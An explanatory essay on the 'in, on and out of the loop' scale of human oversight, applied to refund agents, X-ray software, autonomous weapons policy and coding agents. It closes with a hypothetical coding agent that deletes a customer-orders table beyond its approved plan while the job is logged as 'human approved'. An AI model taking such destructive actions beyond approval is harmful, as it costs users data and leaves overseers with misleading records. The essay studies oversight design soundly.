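# In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop: what the scale says about how directly AI systems act and how much harm they can do

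## The three terms and where they came from

"In the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe how involved a person is when an automated system acts. Engineers were using the first term by the mid-1960s, and soldiers, lawyers, regulators and programmers have since taken up all three. The terms form a rough scale, from a person approving everything to a machine acting alone. Many people also read it as a scale of danger, reasoning that a system can do more harm the less a person is involved.

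Suppose a shop handles customer service with an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. The agent can read a complaint, look up the order, apply the shop's policy and issue a refund. A customer writes that her $40 kettle arrived cracked, and the agent works out that the shop owes her the money. What happens next depends on how the shop has connected the agent to its bank account.

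A shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. If it is cautious, it holds each refund until a clerk checks the order and clicks "approve". This clerk is in the loop, because the system's output has no effect until a person approves it or carries it out. The clerk would also be in the loop if the agent had no access to payments and could only tell the clerk to enter a refund. A busier shop might let refunds go out automatically after ten minutes while a clerk watches the list and can cancel any of them. That clerk is on the loop, because the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. If the shop lets refunds go out without this supervision, everyone is out of the loop, because the system acts and nobody is in a position to approve or stop the individual action. The owner may still notice at the end of the month that refunds have doubled and switch the agent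 off, but the money will already have been paid out.

The first two arrangements are easy to tell apart when the clerk is at lunch. In the shop with the queue, refunds pile up unpaid and customers complain, while the shop with the cancel button pays every refund, including the mistaken ones.

The agent is the same in all three shops. If it misjudges one refund in fifty, it does so in every shop, and the arrangement only determines whether anyone has a chance to catch the mistake. So the scale describes how directly the system's actions affect the world, not how good those actions are.

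### Loops before AI

In control engineering, a loop is a circuit of measurement and correction. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the 20 degrees set on the dial, switches the heater on if the room is colder, and measures again. Engineers call this loop closed because the heater's effect on the room changes the next reading, which in turn controls the heater. A heater on a timer is open-loop. It runs for an hour however warm or cold the room is, because it receives no information about the temperature.

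A person can do what a thermostat does. A driver holding 50 miles an hour without cruise control reads the speedometer, compares her speed with 50, eases or presses the pedal, and reads again. She is literally in the loop, as one of its parts, and if she stops doing this, the car no longer holds its speed.

Engineers took this literally and wrote equations for the person. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history of 1940 to 1985, dates the first such work to 1944 and 1947, when British and American researchers described the human operator of a tank or an aircraft with the same kinds of equations they used for the machinery. For this one class of behaviour, the models eventually predicted human responses with 95% accuracy. Sheridan singles out a 1965 finding by McRuer and colleagues that operators adapt to whatever they are controlling, so the person and the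 machine together behave in much the same way from one machine to the next, which made the combination worth modelling.

An early use of the phrase in a text about AI dates from the same year. In *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications*, written for NASA, M. J. Pedelty (1965) of the American University in Washington began by sorting control systems into those with "a human in the loop" and those without. At first, Pedelty wrote, engineers were willing to leave the person out only where they understood the system thoroughly and could state simply what counted as good performance. Elsewhere, a person still had to use judgement and adapt.

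Pedelty also described how machines take over. Engineers get a system working with a person in the loop, they find out what the person does to control it, and they design machinery that does the same. If the copy is precise and reliable enough, the person can go. If it isn't, the person stays but has less to do. The aircraft autopilot was Pedelty's example of this second outcome. It steadied the aircraft in roll, pitch and heading, which left the pilot free to plan and navigate, but the pilot still had to look out for other aircraft, bad weather and obstructions. Routine work went to the machine and the rest stayed with the human. (Pedelty was in no hurry about the rest. To the question whether AI was ready for immediate use in the space sciences, the review's answer was an unequivocal "no".)

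The same phrase covers both Pedelty's pilot and the refund clerk, but their jobs are quite different. The pilot is there because the autopilot cannot do the whole task, and without a pilot the flight goes wrong. The refund agent can do the whole task without the clerk, and faster, so the clerk is there only to catch its errors. That makes his absence much harder to notice. If he approves everything without looking, the shop runs smoothly until somebody audits the refunds.

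Two categories also did not fit a person who neither steers the machine nor leaves it alone. Engineers called this role supervisory control and had worked on it for machines used where people cannot safely go, under the sea, in space or around nuclear material. Sheridan describes a supervisor who specifies goals and constraints, typically as rules of the form "if the sensors show this, do that". The machine then carries out the task with its own sensors and motors while staying in contact. Sheridan likens this to the relation between a manager and a subordinate. He describes six stages of development, from an operator working on the task by hand to one person supervising several machines. By 2009 American military planners were using "man on the loop" as another name for supervisory control of drones.

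### Weapons

The definitions that most later writers repeat come from the debate over autonomous weapons. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divides robotic weapons by how much a human takes part. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons do both under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and human-out-of-the-loop weapons do both with no human input or interaction. The organisations did not claim to have invented the scheme, and wrote that people "often" divided weapons this way, but their three short definitions were easy for lawyers and journalists to copy.

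They also added a rule that later copies of the scale often leave out. Their target was the "fully autonomous weapon", a term they used for every out-of-the-loop weapon and for any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is so limited that the human is in effect out of the loop. Human Rights Watch kept the rule in its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). So from the start, the people who popularised the scale placed weapons on it by the position the human really occupies, even when the design gives the human a different one.

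*Losing Humanity* cites support for this point from Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer in favour of such weapons. He thought they should have a human override, and that an operator who merely rubber-stamped attacks would provide no effective oversight. He and a colleague at the US Naval War College then replied to the report in *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), which argued that a ban made no sense in law or policy, and matched the three terms to the Pentagon's own categories. Their examples of the middle position were the American Aegis and Patriot systems and Israel's Iron Dome, all of which shoot down incoming missiles or rockets. The only substantive difference between these and a fully autonomous weapon, they wrote, is that a person able to override the system carefully monitors it. As with the refund shops, the machinery can be identical in both cases, and the distinction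 then depends on how carefully the person monitors it.

Military officials have since treated the positions as steps away from having a human in the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli 2026), by a US Army lawyer, traces the phrase from Pedelty's two categories to a Senate hearing in February 2020, where a senator asked General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then in charge of North American air defence, about the human role in military decisions. O'Shaughnessy wanted to move from systems with a human in the loop, or where the human, as he put it, "is the loop", to systems with a human on the loop. Machines would do what they can at "the speed of relevance", and people would keep the decisions they ethically must make. In 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that having a human in the loop for every autonomous decision was no longer possible.

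Other parts of the American government kept using the phrase to make commitments. The same year, the White House barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon should drop the vocabulary, partly because nobody can say where a given loop begins and ends.

### Regulators and programmers

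The terms reached civilian AI policy with little change. In April 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019). Under "human agency and oversight", the guidelines list three possible mechanisms: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and "human-in-command", which is roughly a person who decides whether and when to use the system at all. The list doesn't include machines acting alone, as one would expect of a list of kinds of oversight.

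The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data-protection regulator, the PDPC, keeps all three positions and advises companies to choose among them by assessing the probability and severity of harm from a decision. In its example, an online shop wants to automate its food recommendations. A bad recommendation does little damage, so the assessment points to leaving humans out of the loop. A footnote adds that having a human in the loop is unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in a driverless car.

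This scheme is harder to apply to AI agents, because they take many small actions where older software produced one decision. Singapore published a separate framework for agents in January 2026, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it revised the framework in May. IMDA, the agency behind the framework, wants companies to adapt "human-in-the-loop" to account for automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue without checking it against other available information. It recommends that a person approve significant steps, such as high-stakes or irreversible ones, and that companies regularly audit whether the oversight works.

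Programmers have moved further from the terms' earlier meanings. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026), the loop is the cycle in which a coding agent writes, tests and revises code. A developer outside the loop says what she wants and leaves the agent to do it, which people call "vibe coding". A developer in the loop inspects each line and soon becomes the bottleneck, because agents write faster than people read. These two uses match the refund desk example.

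But Morris, who works at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, uses "on the loop" differently, for a developer who builds and improves the agent's harness, meaning the specifications, quality checks and guidance that steer its work. When the agent produces bad code, this developer fixes the harness, whereas a developer in the loop fixes the code itself. In the shop, Morris's clerk would spend the day rewriting the refund policy instead of watching payments. That may well prevent more bad refunds than a tired clerk with a cancel button would. But no one could stop a bad refund as it goes out, so by the definitions above Morris's clerk is out of the loop.

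"Loop" has also come to mean the automation itself. O'Reilly's *Loop Engineering* describes developers who, instead of prompting a coding agent by hand, build a small system that finds the work, assigns it, checks it and decides what comes next. The developer Jon Udell, quoted in Willison (2026), objects that "human in the loop" cedes authority to the machines. He would rather speak of people inviting agents into their own loop.

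Machine learning uses "human in the loop" in another sense, which causes a good deal of confusion. Here the phrase means that people help to build the model by labeling training examples, correcting its outputs, or judging the cases it would learn most from. This work can change how a system behaves for years, but it doesn't require anyone to check the finished system's individual actions. A shop could train its refund agent on ten thousand examples that clerks had corrected by hand and then let it issue every refund unwatched. As the scale uses the term, that agent has no human in the loop.

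It is unclear whether the scale ranks AI systems by potential harm, as people commonly assume. If companies follow Singapore's advice to involve a person wherever harm would be severe and automate the rest, the most dangerous systems will have a human in the loop and the harmless ones will run alone. Anyone who takes more automation as a sign of more danger will then rank these systems in the wrong order. Whether the person makes a dangerous system safe depends on how many of its bad outputs they stop.

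It is also unclear where systems that only give advice belong on the scale. PDPC's example of a human in the loop is a doctor who uses AI to suggest diagnoses and treatments and makes the final decision. Its example of humans out of the loop is software that suggests products to shoppers. But the shopper makes the final decision too, and PDPC itself gives that as the reason a bad suggestion does little harm. The two examples are at opposite ends of the scale, even though in both of them software recommends and a person chooses. If the doctor accepts nearly every suggestion, it is hard to say which end that system belongs at.

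## What the scale measures

The doctor who accepts nearly every suggestion is hard to place because the three positions describe a single property of a system, and people tend to read several others into them. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) call this property directness of impact, the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening. They count it as one of four properties that give a system more agency, a word they use narrowly, without implying consciousness.

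The other three characteristics concern how the system works. Underspecification is the degree to which it can reach a goal without being told how. A refund agent told to "settle complaints fairly" has more of it than one that follows a table of rules. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if it was built to achieve one measurable objective, such as keeping customer ratings above four stars. Long-term planning covers decisions that build on one another and predictions about the distant future. An agent plans in this sense when it overpays a customer today because she will probably spend more next year.

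These marks often rise together, so they are easy to confuse. Chan and colleagues compare two ways of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks and reads the papers, and writes the review. A more agentic system needs only the topic, so it works with both fewer instructions and less human involvement. In the refund shop examples, by contrast, only directness changes from one shop to the next.

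"Autonomy" would be the obvious word for this, and Chan and colleagues agree that it comes closest, but they avoid it because it also covers some of the other three marks. Their example is the factory robot. A welding arm can run for days without an operator, which makes it autonomous by a common definition in robotics, and nobody mediates between the arm and the car door. Yet they deny that it has agency, because it works strictly inside the factory and affects only the product it makes. That is a sensible verdict, but it rests on how far the robot's effects can reach, which is not one of their four marks. A welding arm and an agent with access to a company's bank account can act equally directly and still differ enormously in the damage they can do.

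### If the human does nothing

Asking what happens while the clerk is at lunch distinguishes the queue from the cancel button, and it also works as a general test of position. If refunds go out while he is away, he is not in the loop. He is on the loop if he could have stopped the payment by objecting had he been there, and out of the loop if he could not.

The scale sorts systems by what happens when the human does nothing. If the human is in the loop, the output has no effect; if on the loop, it takes effect unless someone stops it; if out of the loop, it takes effect regardless. Applying the scale doesn't require judging how intelligent the system is.

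Whether an operator can override a system matters because two systems can look identical until somebody tries. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a US National Research Council study of automation in air traffic control, uses the word "authority" for a machine's power to do things that its operator cannot override. The Airbus A320 has flight envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within safe limits, and a pilot can override it only by switching off some of the flight control computers. On the MD-11 and the Boeing 777 the limits are soft and the crew can push past them, though a pilot who never did so would not notice the difference.

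Users of AI agents often do not know what will happen if they do nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over, and some hesitated to type anything because they could not tell how far the agent would go in response. A similarly confused clerk might believe that refunds wait for his approval when they go out after ten minutes unless he stops them. He would be on the loop while thinking he was in it, which is probably worse than knowing he is out of it.

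The test shows what happens by default, and "no effect" is not always the safe default. If a refund goes unpaid, the customer waits a few days. But if a hospital's software detects a collapsed lung and nobody opens the message, the patient is no better off than without the software.

The test leaves out several other things that affect harm, including capability, as the refund shops showed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also separates capability from autonomy. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, a choice they can make for a strong agent or a weak one. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, which it defines, unlike Chan and colleagues, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out.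 In practice, that capacity depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unwatched in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy.

The scale doesn't measure severity either, meaning how bad the result of one harmful output is and how hard it is to reverse. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, illustrate this by comparing a land mine with a toaster. Both use very simple mechanical switches, and both have humans out of the loop once somebody has activated them. For this reason, Scharre and Horowitz treat the human's position as only one of three independent dimensions of autonomy, along with the machine's complexity and the kind of task it performs.

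The scale doesn't measure volume either. If one refund in fifty is a mistake, a shop that pays 20 refunds a day makes about two mistakes in a five-day week, while a shop that pays 5,000 a day makes about a hundred mistakes daily. Chan and colleagues warn that systems making low-stakes decisions can do lasting damage in aggregate, and cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States.

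A human's position on the scale also doesn't depend on whether they understand the case. One clerk might see the customer's message, a photograph of the cracked kettle and the order history, while another sees only a refund number, "$40" and a button. Both are in the loop, because no money moves until they click. Feng and colleagues add that involving the user can make the result worse if the material is so complex that the user cannot follow it and introduces errors the agent would have avoided.

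In practice, the position people choose often depends on the stakes. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a study of the automated loops that developers write for coding agents, found a human approval step in 36% of the loops in a public collection, and found that these steps cluster where actions are destructive, financial, external or in live production systems. An approval step in one of these loops therefore suggests that the stakes are higher than usual, although the position itself does not measure them.

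### Ten levels, four functions and five roles

The best-known finer scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied how people and computers could share control of underwater vehicles, including their mechanical arms and sensors. Its ten levels describe how a human and a computer can divide a decision between them. The table below paraphrases Sheridan's 1987 version, as printed by the National Research Council, and gives the matching position in the last column.

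| Level | What the computer does | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No system to place |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out that one if the human approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Out of the loop |
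| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it decides to | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | Out of the loop |

The cautious refund shop is at level 5, or at level 4 if the agent has no access to payments. The shop with the ten-minute delay is at level 6. The shop that lets everything through is at level 8 if the owner can look up past refunds.

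Levels 2 to 5 record how much of the choice the computer has already made before the person sees it, while levels 7 to 10 record what the person finds out afterwards. The three positions record neither. What the person finds out afterwards can matter a good deal, since an owner who gets a notice of every refund might spot a fraud by the evening, while one who has to go looking might take a month.

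Only level 6 corresponds to a human on the loop. At level 7, as the National Research Council notes, the operator learns what the automation did but cannot influence the decision. Level 6 fits a single action with a countdown much better than a continuous one. None of the ten descriptions quite covers a driver who watches a car steer itself and can take over at any moment.

The council's advice on choosing a level also depends on the severity of possible harm, which the list does not include. The council suggests that most people would want a washing machine at level 7 or higher and a baby-sitting robot at level 2 or 1.

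Sheridan returned to the levels with two colleagues in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). They observed that the ten levels mainly describe deciding and acting, though a machine can also take over the work that comes before a decision. So they distinguished four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

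Four separate ratings can reveal a kind of control that is easy to miss. Suppose the refund agent cannot pay or recommend anything and only collects the customer's emails for the clerk. It leaves out the one in which she mentions dropping the kettle. The clerk reads the file, decides by himself and enters the refund by hand. He is in the loop under the three-position scheme. The agent rates very low on the ten-level scale because it has offered him no course of action. The four separate ratings show a high level of automation in gathering information, which is where the mistake happened.

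Feng and colleagues built their scale for AI agents around the role the user plays. They illustrate it with a single request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and they keep the agent's model and tools the same throughout.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its share at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expertise, and the user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take control. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it needs something like a password or consent to a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read activity logs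 and shut everything off with an emergency switch.

This scale also describes who leads the work, which neither the three positions nor the ten levels directly address. Its "user" may be another AI agent, so an agent at level 4 could get every approval it needs from a second agent, with no person involved. Feng and colleagues would still call the first agent an agent with an approver, but by the definitions used here the human is out of the loop.

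Level 4 is also hard to match to any single position, even with a human approver. If the refund agent pays small sums by itself and asks a clerk about anything over $200, the clerk is in the loop for large refunds and out of it for small ones. How many refunds he sees depends on where the shop sets the limit.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents for chemistry, proposes measuring this by dividing the number of mandatory human gates in a workflow by the number of consequential decisions. If 50 of 1,000 refunds wait for the clerk, the rate is 0.05. If the shop lowers the limit to $20 and 600 wait, the rate is 0.6, though the shop would be at level 4 in both cases. The rate is an improvement on a label alone, but it doesn't show whether anyone stops anything at the gates, and somebody still has to decide which decisions are consequential.

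Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level, but it partly mixes autonomy with capability, which they had carefully separated. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the pass mark, it counts as level 5. If not, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. An agent that stops because it needs permission will rightly fail the first round, but so will one that isn't good enough at the tasks. A shop could run that second agent unattended all year, and the evaluation would still give it a low level of autonomy, a mistake the lunch-break test would avoid.

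### An X-ray reader on every scale

Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for collapsed lungs and other problems on chest X-rays. At first the software lists every finding it considered, with a score for each, and the radiologist reads the image and writes the report. Later the hospital changes a setting, and the software names only the most likely finding. Then the hospital has the software write the whole report, which enters the patient's record once the radiologist signs it. Eventually the software files reports without a signature for images it scores as normal, and the radiologist reads only the other images. She might get a list of the filed reports every evening, or she might have to look them up.

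| What the software does | Three positions | Ten levels | Deciding and acting | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all findings with scores | In the loop | 2 | Little automation of deciding, none of acting | Operator |
| Names one finding | In the loop | 4 | More automation of deciding, none of acting | Operator |
| Writes a report for signature | In the loop | 5 | Much automation of both | Approver, arguably |
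| Files normal reports, sends a nightly list | Out of the loop | 7 | Full automation of both, for normal images | Observer |
| Files normal reports, keeps a log | Out of the loop | 8 | Full automation of both, for normal images | Observer |

The software's analysis of the image is equally automated in every row. The third row is awkward for Feng and colleagues because two parts of their scale conflict. The software does all the work and the radiologist only signs, which makes her an approver at level 4. But the software also needs her approval every time, which they say means low autonomy.

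By Chan and colleagues' four marks, the reader in the first three rows is nearly the opposite of the factory robot. It affects nothing without a human, but if its developers trained it on labelled images, nobody specified step by step how to recognise a collapsed lung, whereas engineers normally program a welding arm's movements in detail.

The first three rows have the same label on the three-position scale, but the radiologist's job differs greatly between them. In the first, she has to reach her own conclusion, because a list of scores isn't a diagnosis. In the third, she could sign the finished report without looking at the image, and to disagree she would have to rewrite it. Whether this changes her conclusions depends on how strongly advice influences people, which needs separate evidence. The last two rows also share a label. With the nightly list, a radiologist who notices a name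 she is worried about can call the patient back the next morning. With only a log, she has to suspect a problem before she has a reason to check.

No row describes another possible setting, in which the software sorts the queue so that images it scores as urgent come first. The radiologist still reads every image and makes every diagnosis, but nobody approves the order, so a collapsed lung that the software misses could go unread until evening. She is in the loop for the diagnosis but, unless she checks the order, out of the loop for the queue. Scharre and Horowitz say that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless unless one names the task, and this example supports their view.

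### Three positions or ten in a rule

One practical defence of the coarse scale, which is partly right, is that regulators can write three positions into a rule much more easily than ten levels. A rule needs a boundary that an inspector can check, and she can check whether a system is "in the loop" by sending the clerk to lunch and watching whether the account changes. It is hard to imagine a law that depends on the difference between level 8 and level 9. Finer scales have also multiplied, and Scharre and Horowitz write that different authors' levels of autonomy rarely match. They add that the US Defense Science Board abandoned levels altogether in a 2012 report.

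But a scale can have more than three levels and still work in a rule. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, cites SAE J3016, the engineering standard for driving automation, as proof that graduated levels can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice where safety is at stake. SAE J3016 has six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 3 the car drives and the person need not watch the road, but must take over when the car requests it. This person fits none of the three positions, because she does not approve or supervise the car's actions but is not out of the loop either.

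The driving scale has an advantage over general scales because it covers one task. Still, people who write rules for AI agents seem to be settling on about five steps. TrustX adopted Feng and colleagues' five roles and asks for stricter controls at higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) also defines five levels and matches each to a range of Sheridan and Verplank's ten.

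Feng and colleagues go further and propose "autonomy certificates". A third party would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. The proposal shows how the five levels could become an enforceable rule, at least on paper. They also caution that if a level 4 agent can earn money on its own after a simple approval from its user, it is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no approval, and a rule that separates them by level achieves very little.

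The three terms are also less settled than the defence assumes. Singapore's definition of "out of the loop", which *Mind The Gap* (2026) quotes in a critique of AI law, requires that humans have no option to override the system. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* uses the same phrase for an agent that acts alone "with occasional guidance". It counts a human as in the loop if she approves every consequential action, even though other actions go unchecked. Two companies following the same rule could therefore do quite different things if they define its terms differently.

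*Mind The Gap* makes a more basic objection, that lawmakers should not treat autonomy as a matter of degree at all. Engineers turn a chatbot into an agent by wrapping the model in a program that repeatedly turns its text into a command, runs the command and feeds back the result. Removing a person does not do this. The paper is right about that, which explains why we learn so little about what a system can do by counting humans. But engineers can put an approval step between the text and the command, so the human's position remains a separate choice that a rule can control.

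Three positions are enough for a rule that a person must click before any payment leaves. A regulator who wants a person to judge the case needs more than any of these scales offers. The first three X-ray settings all satisfy the requirement that a radiologist be in the loop, including the one where she signs a finished report. A ten-level scale would let the regulator forbid that setting, but he would need a separate rule to require that she look at the image before she sees the software's answer.

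## Deciding which loop is meant

In the radiologist's case, the two decisions are easy to separate because diagnosing X-rays and sorting the queue are plainly different jobs. Often, though, people disagree about where one decision ends and the next begins within a single activity, so they give the same system different positions on the scale.

### The last human decision

A fighter pilot who fires an AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991, first picks up an aircraft on radar and works out that it is hostile. After he launches the missile, it works alone. It flies to a preset volume of sky, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft, calculates how to intercept it and destroys it. The example comes from *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a discussion card for teams developing AI for Britain's Ministry of Defence. The pilot is in the loop if the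 loop is his decision to launch, and out of it if the loop is the missile's flight to the target.

DiNapoli finds the same problem in adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead by working the throttle and brakes. A driver who uses it is in the loop if the loop covers everything she does, including steering and switching the system on. If it covers only speed and distance, she is on the loop, because she only monitors. The lunch-break test doesn't settle the matter until somebody names the action, because the car slows down for a lorry in front without her help but leaves the road if she stops steering.

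Joseph Chapa, a Pentagon official whom DiNapoli cites, argues that a person's place depends entirely on how one draws the loop. Chapa applied General Norman Schwarzkopf's Gulf War briefing to an imaginary swarm of autonomous drones and concluded that one could describe the swarm as having a person in, on or out of the loop.

People disagree widely about how much the loop includes. The former judge James Baker holds that a human is always in the loop, since a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine. By that standard, the shop whose agent pays every refund unwatched has a human in the loop, the owner who switched the agent on, and the phrase no longer excludes anything. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, instead counts a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. By his standard, the AMRAAM pilot seems to be out of the loop too.

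The Israeli Harpy drone shows why the choice matters. Since the early 1990s the Harpy has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars by itself. The Harpy's operator and the AMRAAM pilot both make their last decision at launch. But the pilot has already picked out one aircraft and judged it hostile, whereas the Harpy still has to find its radar, possibly one that nobody on the launching side knew about. Similarly, a clerk might approve a $40 refund for one cracked kettle, or approve "refunds for everyone who deserves one today" and leave nearly all the choosing to the machine.

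So it helps to find the last human decision and ask how much it leaves open. The answer distinguishes the missile from the drone, even though the word "launch" applies to both. The vocabulary itself remains ambiguous.

### Where the Pentagon draws the line

American policy on these weapons builds on a similar idea. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sorts weapons by who selects the target, and its three categories roughly match the three positions. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the current version revises it without radically changing it.

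| Category in the directive | What happens once somebody activates the weapon | Usual loop term |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | It engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | It selects and engages targets, and an operator can intervene and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable | On the loop |
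| Autonomous | It selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator | Out of the loop |

Operator-supervised weapons are formally a subset of autonomous ones. The loop terms in the last column come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, because the directive does not use them.

Even officials get this wrong. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Pentagon's defences against small drones, told reporters that existing policy did not authorize the military to have a human out of the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, said he was "simply wrong". The Congressional Research Service agrees that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Most need approval from three senior officials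 before development and again before use.

The directive requires every weapon to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement counts human decisions that the categories leave out. According to the Research Service, it can be enough for a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. A Harpy could therefore be classed as out of the loop, because it selects its own targets, even though the person who launched it exercised all the judgement that the policy demands. The two parts of the policy are consistent, but a reader who takes "human judgment" to mean "human in the loop" will misunderstand what it permits.

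The AMRAAM is easier to classify. The directive lists "fire and forget" homing weapons as semi-autonomous, provided the operators use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the missile's seeker will see only the targets they selected. The classification therefore depends on how the pilot uses the missile as well as on the hardware. If he fired the same missile into a patch of sky where he only expected to find enemies, the missile would be selecting its target, and the launch would seem to count as autonomous under the definitions.

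### When the tanks scatter

The hardest phrase in the directive is "specific target group". It means a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class or type, such as a particular model of tank. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026), Tan tests the phrase on a case where the group changes after the operator has selected it.

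Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade sends a swarm of drones to destroy it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan thinks it is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they do, and break the laws of war while searching, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

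The answer depends on what the commander selected. If it was the formation, then the formation no longer exists, and drones that hunt for tanks among the trees are choosing their own targets. If the commander selected the vehicles themselves, say twelve of them, wherever they might go, then a human has chosen every target, but the drones now have to tell those twelve tanks from any others nearby. A drone that recognises only the model of tank cannot do this, and would be attacking a type of target, which the definition rules out. So the swarm could change from a semi-autonomous weapon to an autonomous one during its flight, with no change to its software, because the enemy moved.

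Another clause of the directive partly resolves this. It requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions or, if they can't, to break it off or get further input from an operator. This works well if the commander has set limits, such as half an hour and two square kilometres. If the order was just "that formation", the drones have no limits to check the new situation against. They may also be unable to contact an operator. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because these could keep working where the enemy has jammed the radio.

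### What a system can do and how people set it

The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can fit every category. According to Tan, it can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones, and could plausibly count as autonomous by some measures. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described a more cautious arrangement, in which the drone finds a potential target and the operator decides whether to attack.

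The drone's capability is the same whether its operator is in, on or out of the loop. Anduril's chief executive describes a use in which nothing happens if the operator does nothing, so the operator is in the loop. A different setting, or just a different standing order, would put the operator on the loop or out of it. Tan concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because somebody has chosen to let it act alone.

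The distinction makes past events hard to classify. According to a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, was used in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts called it a fully autonomous weapon. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. Both sides could be right about the hardware and still disagree about what happened, because that depends on how someone set the drone that day.

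In estimating potential harm, the setting indicates how much the system can do today without a person, while the capability indicates how much it could do after somebody changes the setting, which in the refund shop might take one click. The directive sensibly accounts for both. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes generally goes through the senior review for autonomous ones, and military commanders may not use a weapon outside its approved category without fresh approval. The weak point is that a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the review if it has no mode in which it is "intended" to work autonomously, so a drone with the necessary sensors and software could avoid the review as long as nobody planned to use it autonomously.

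### Approving a plan for a coding agent

The same difficulty arises in ordinary office work. Some coding agents can write a plan and wait for the user's approval before they start. Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a slow website. The agent proposes to find the slow database queries, add indexes, delete old test data and run the tests. She reads and approves the plan, and the agent runs sixty commands while she is away making coffee.

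She was in the loop for the plan because nothing happened until she approved it. She was out of the loop for the sixty commands, though she would have been on the loop if she had stayed to watch, ready to stop them. Suppose one command deletes a table of last year's customer orders, which the agent mistook for test data. She approved deleting test data but not that table, and if the company records the whole job as "human approved", it will hide the difference.

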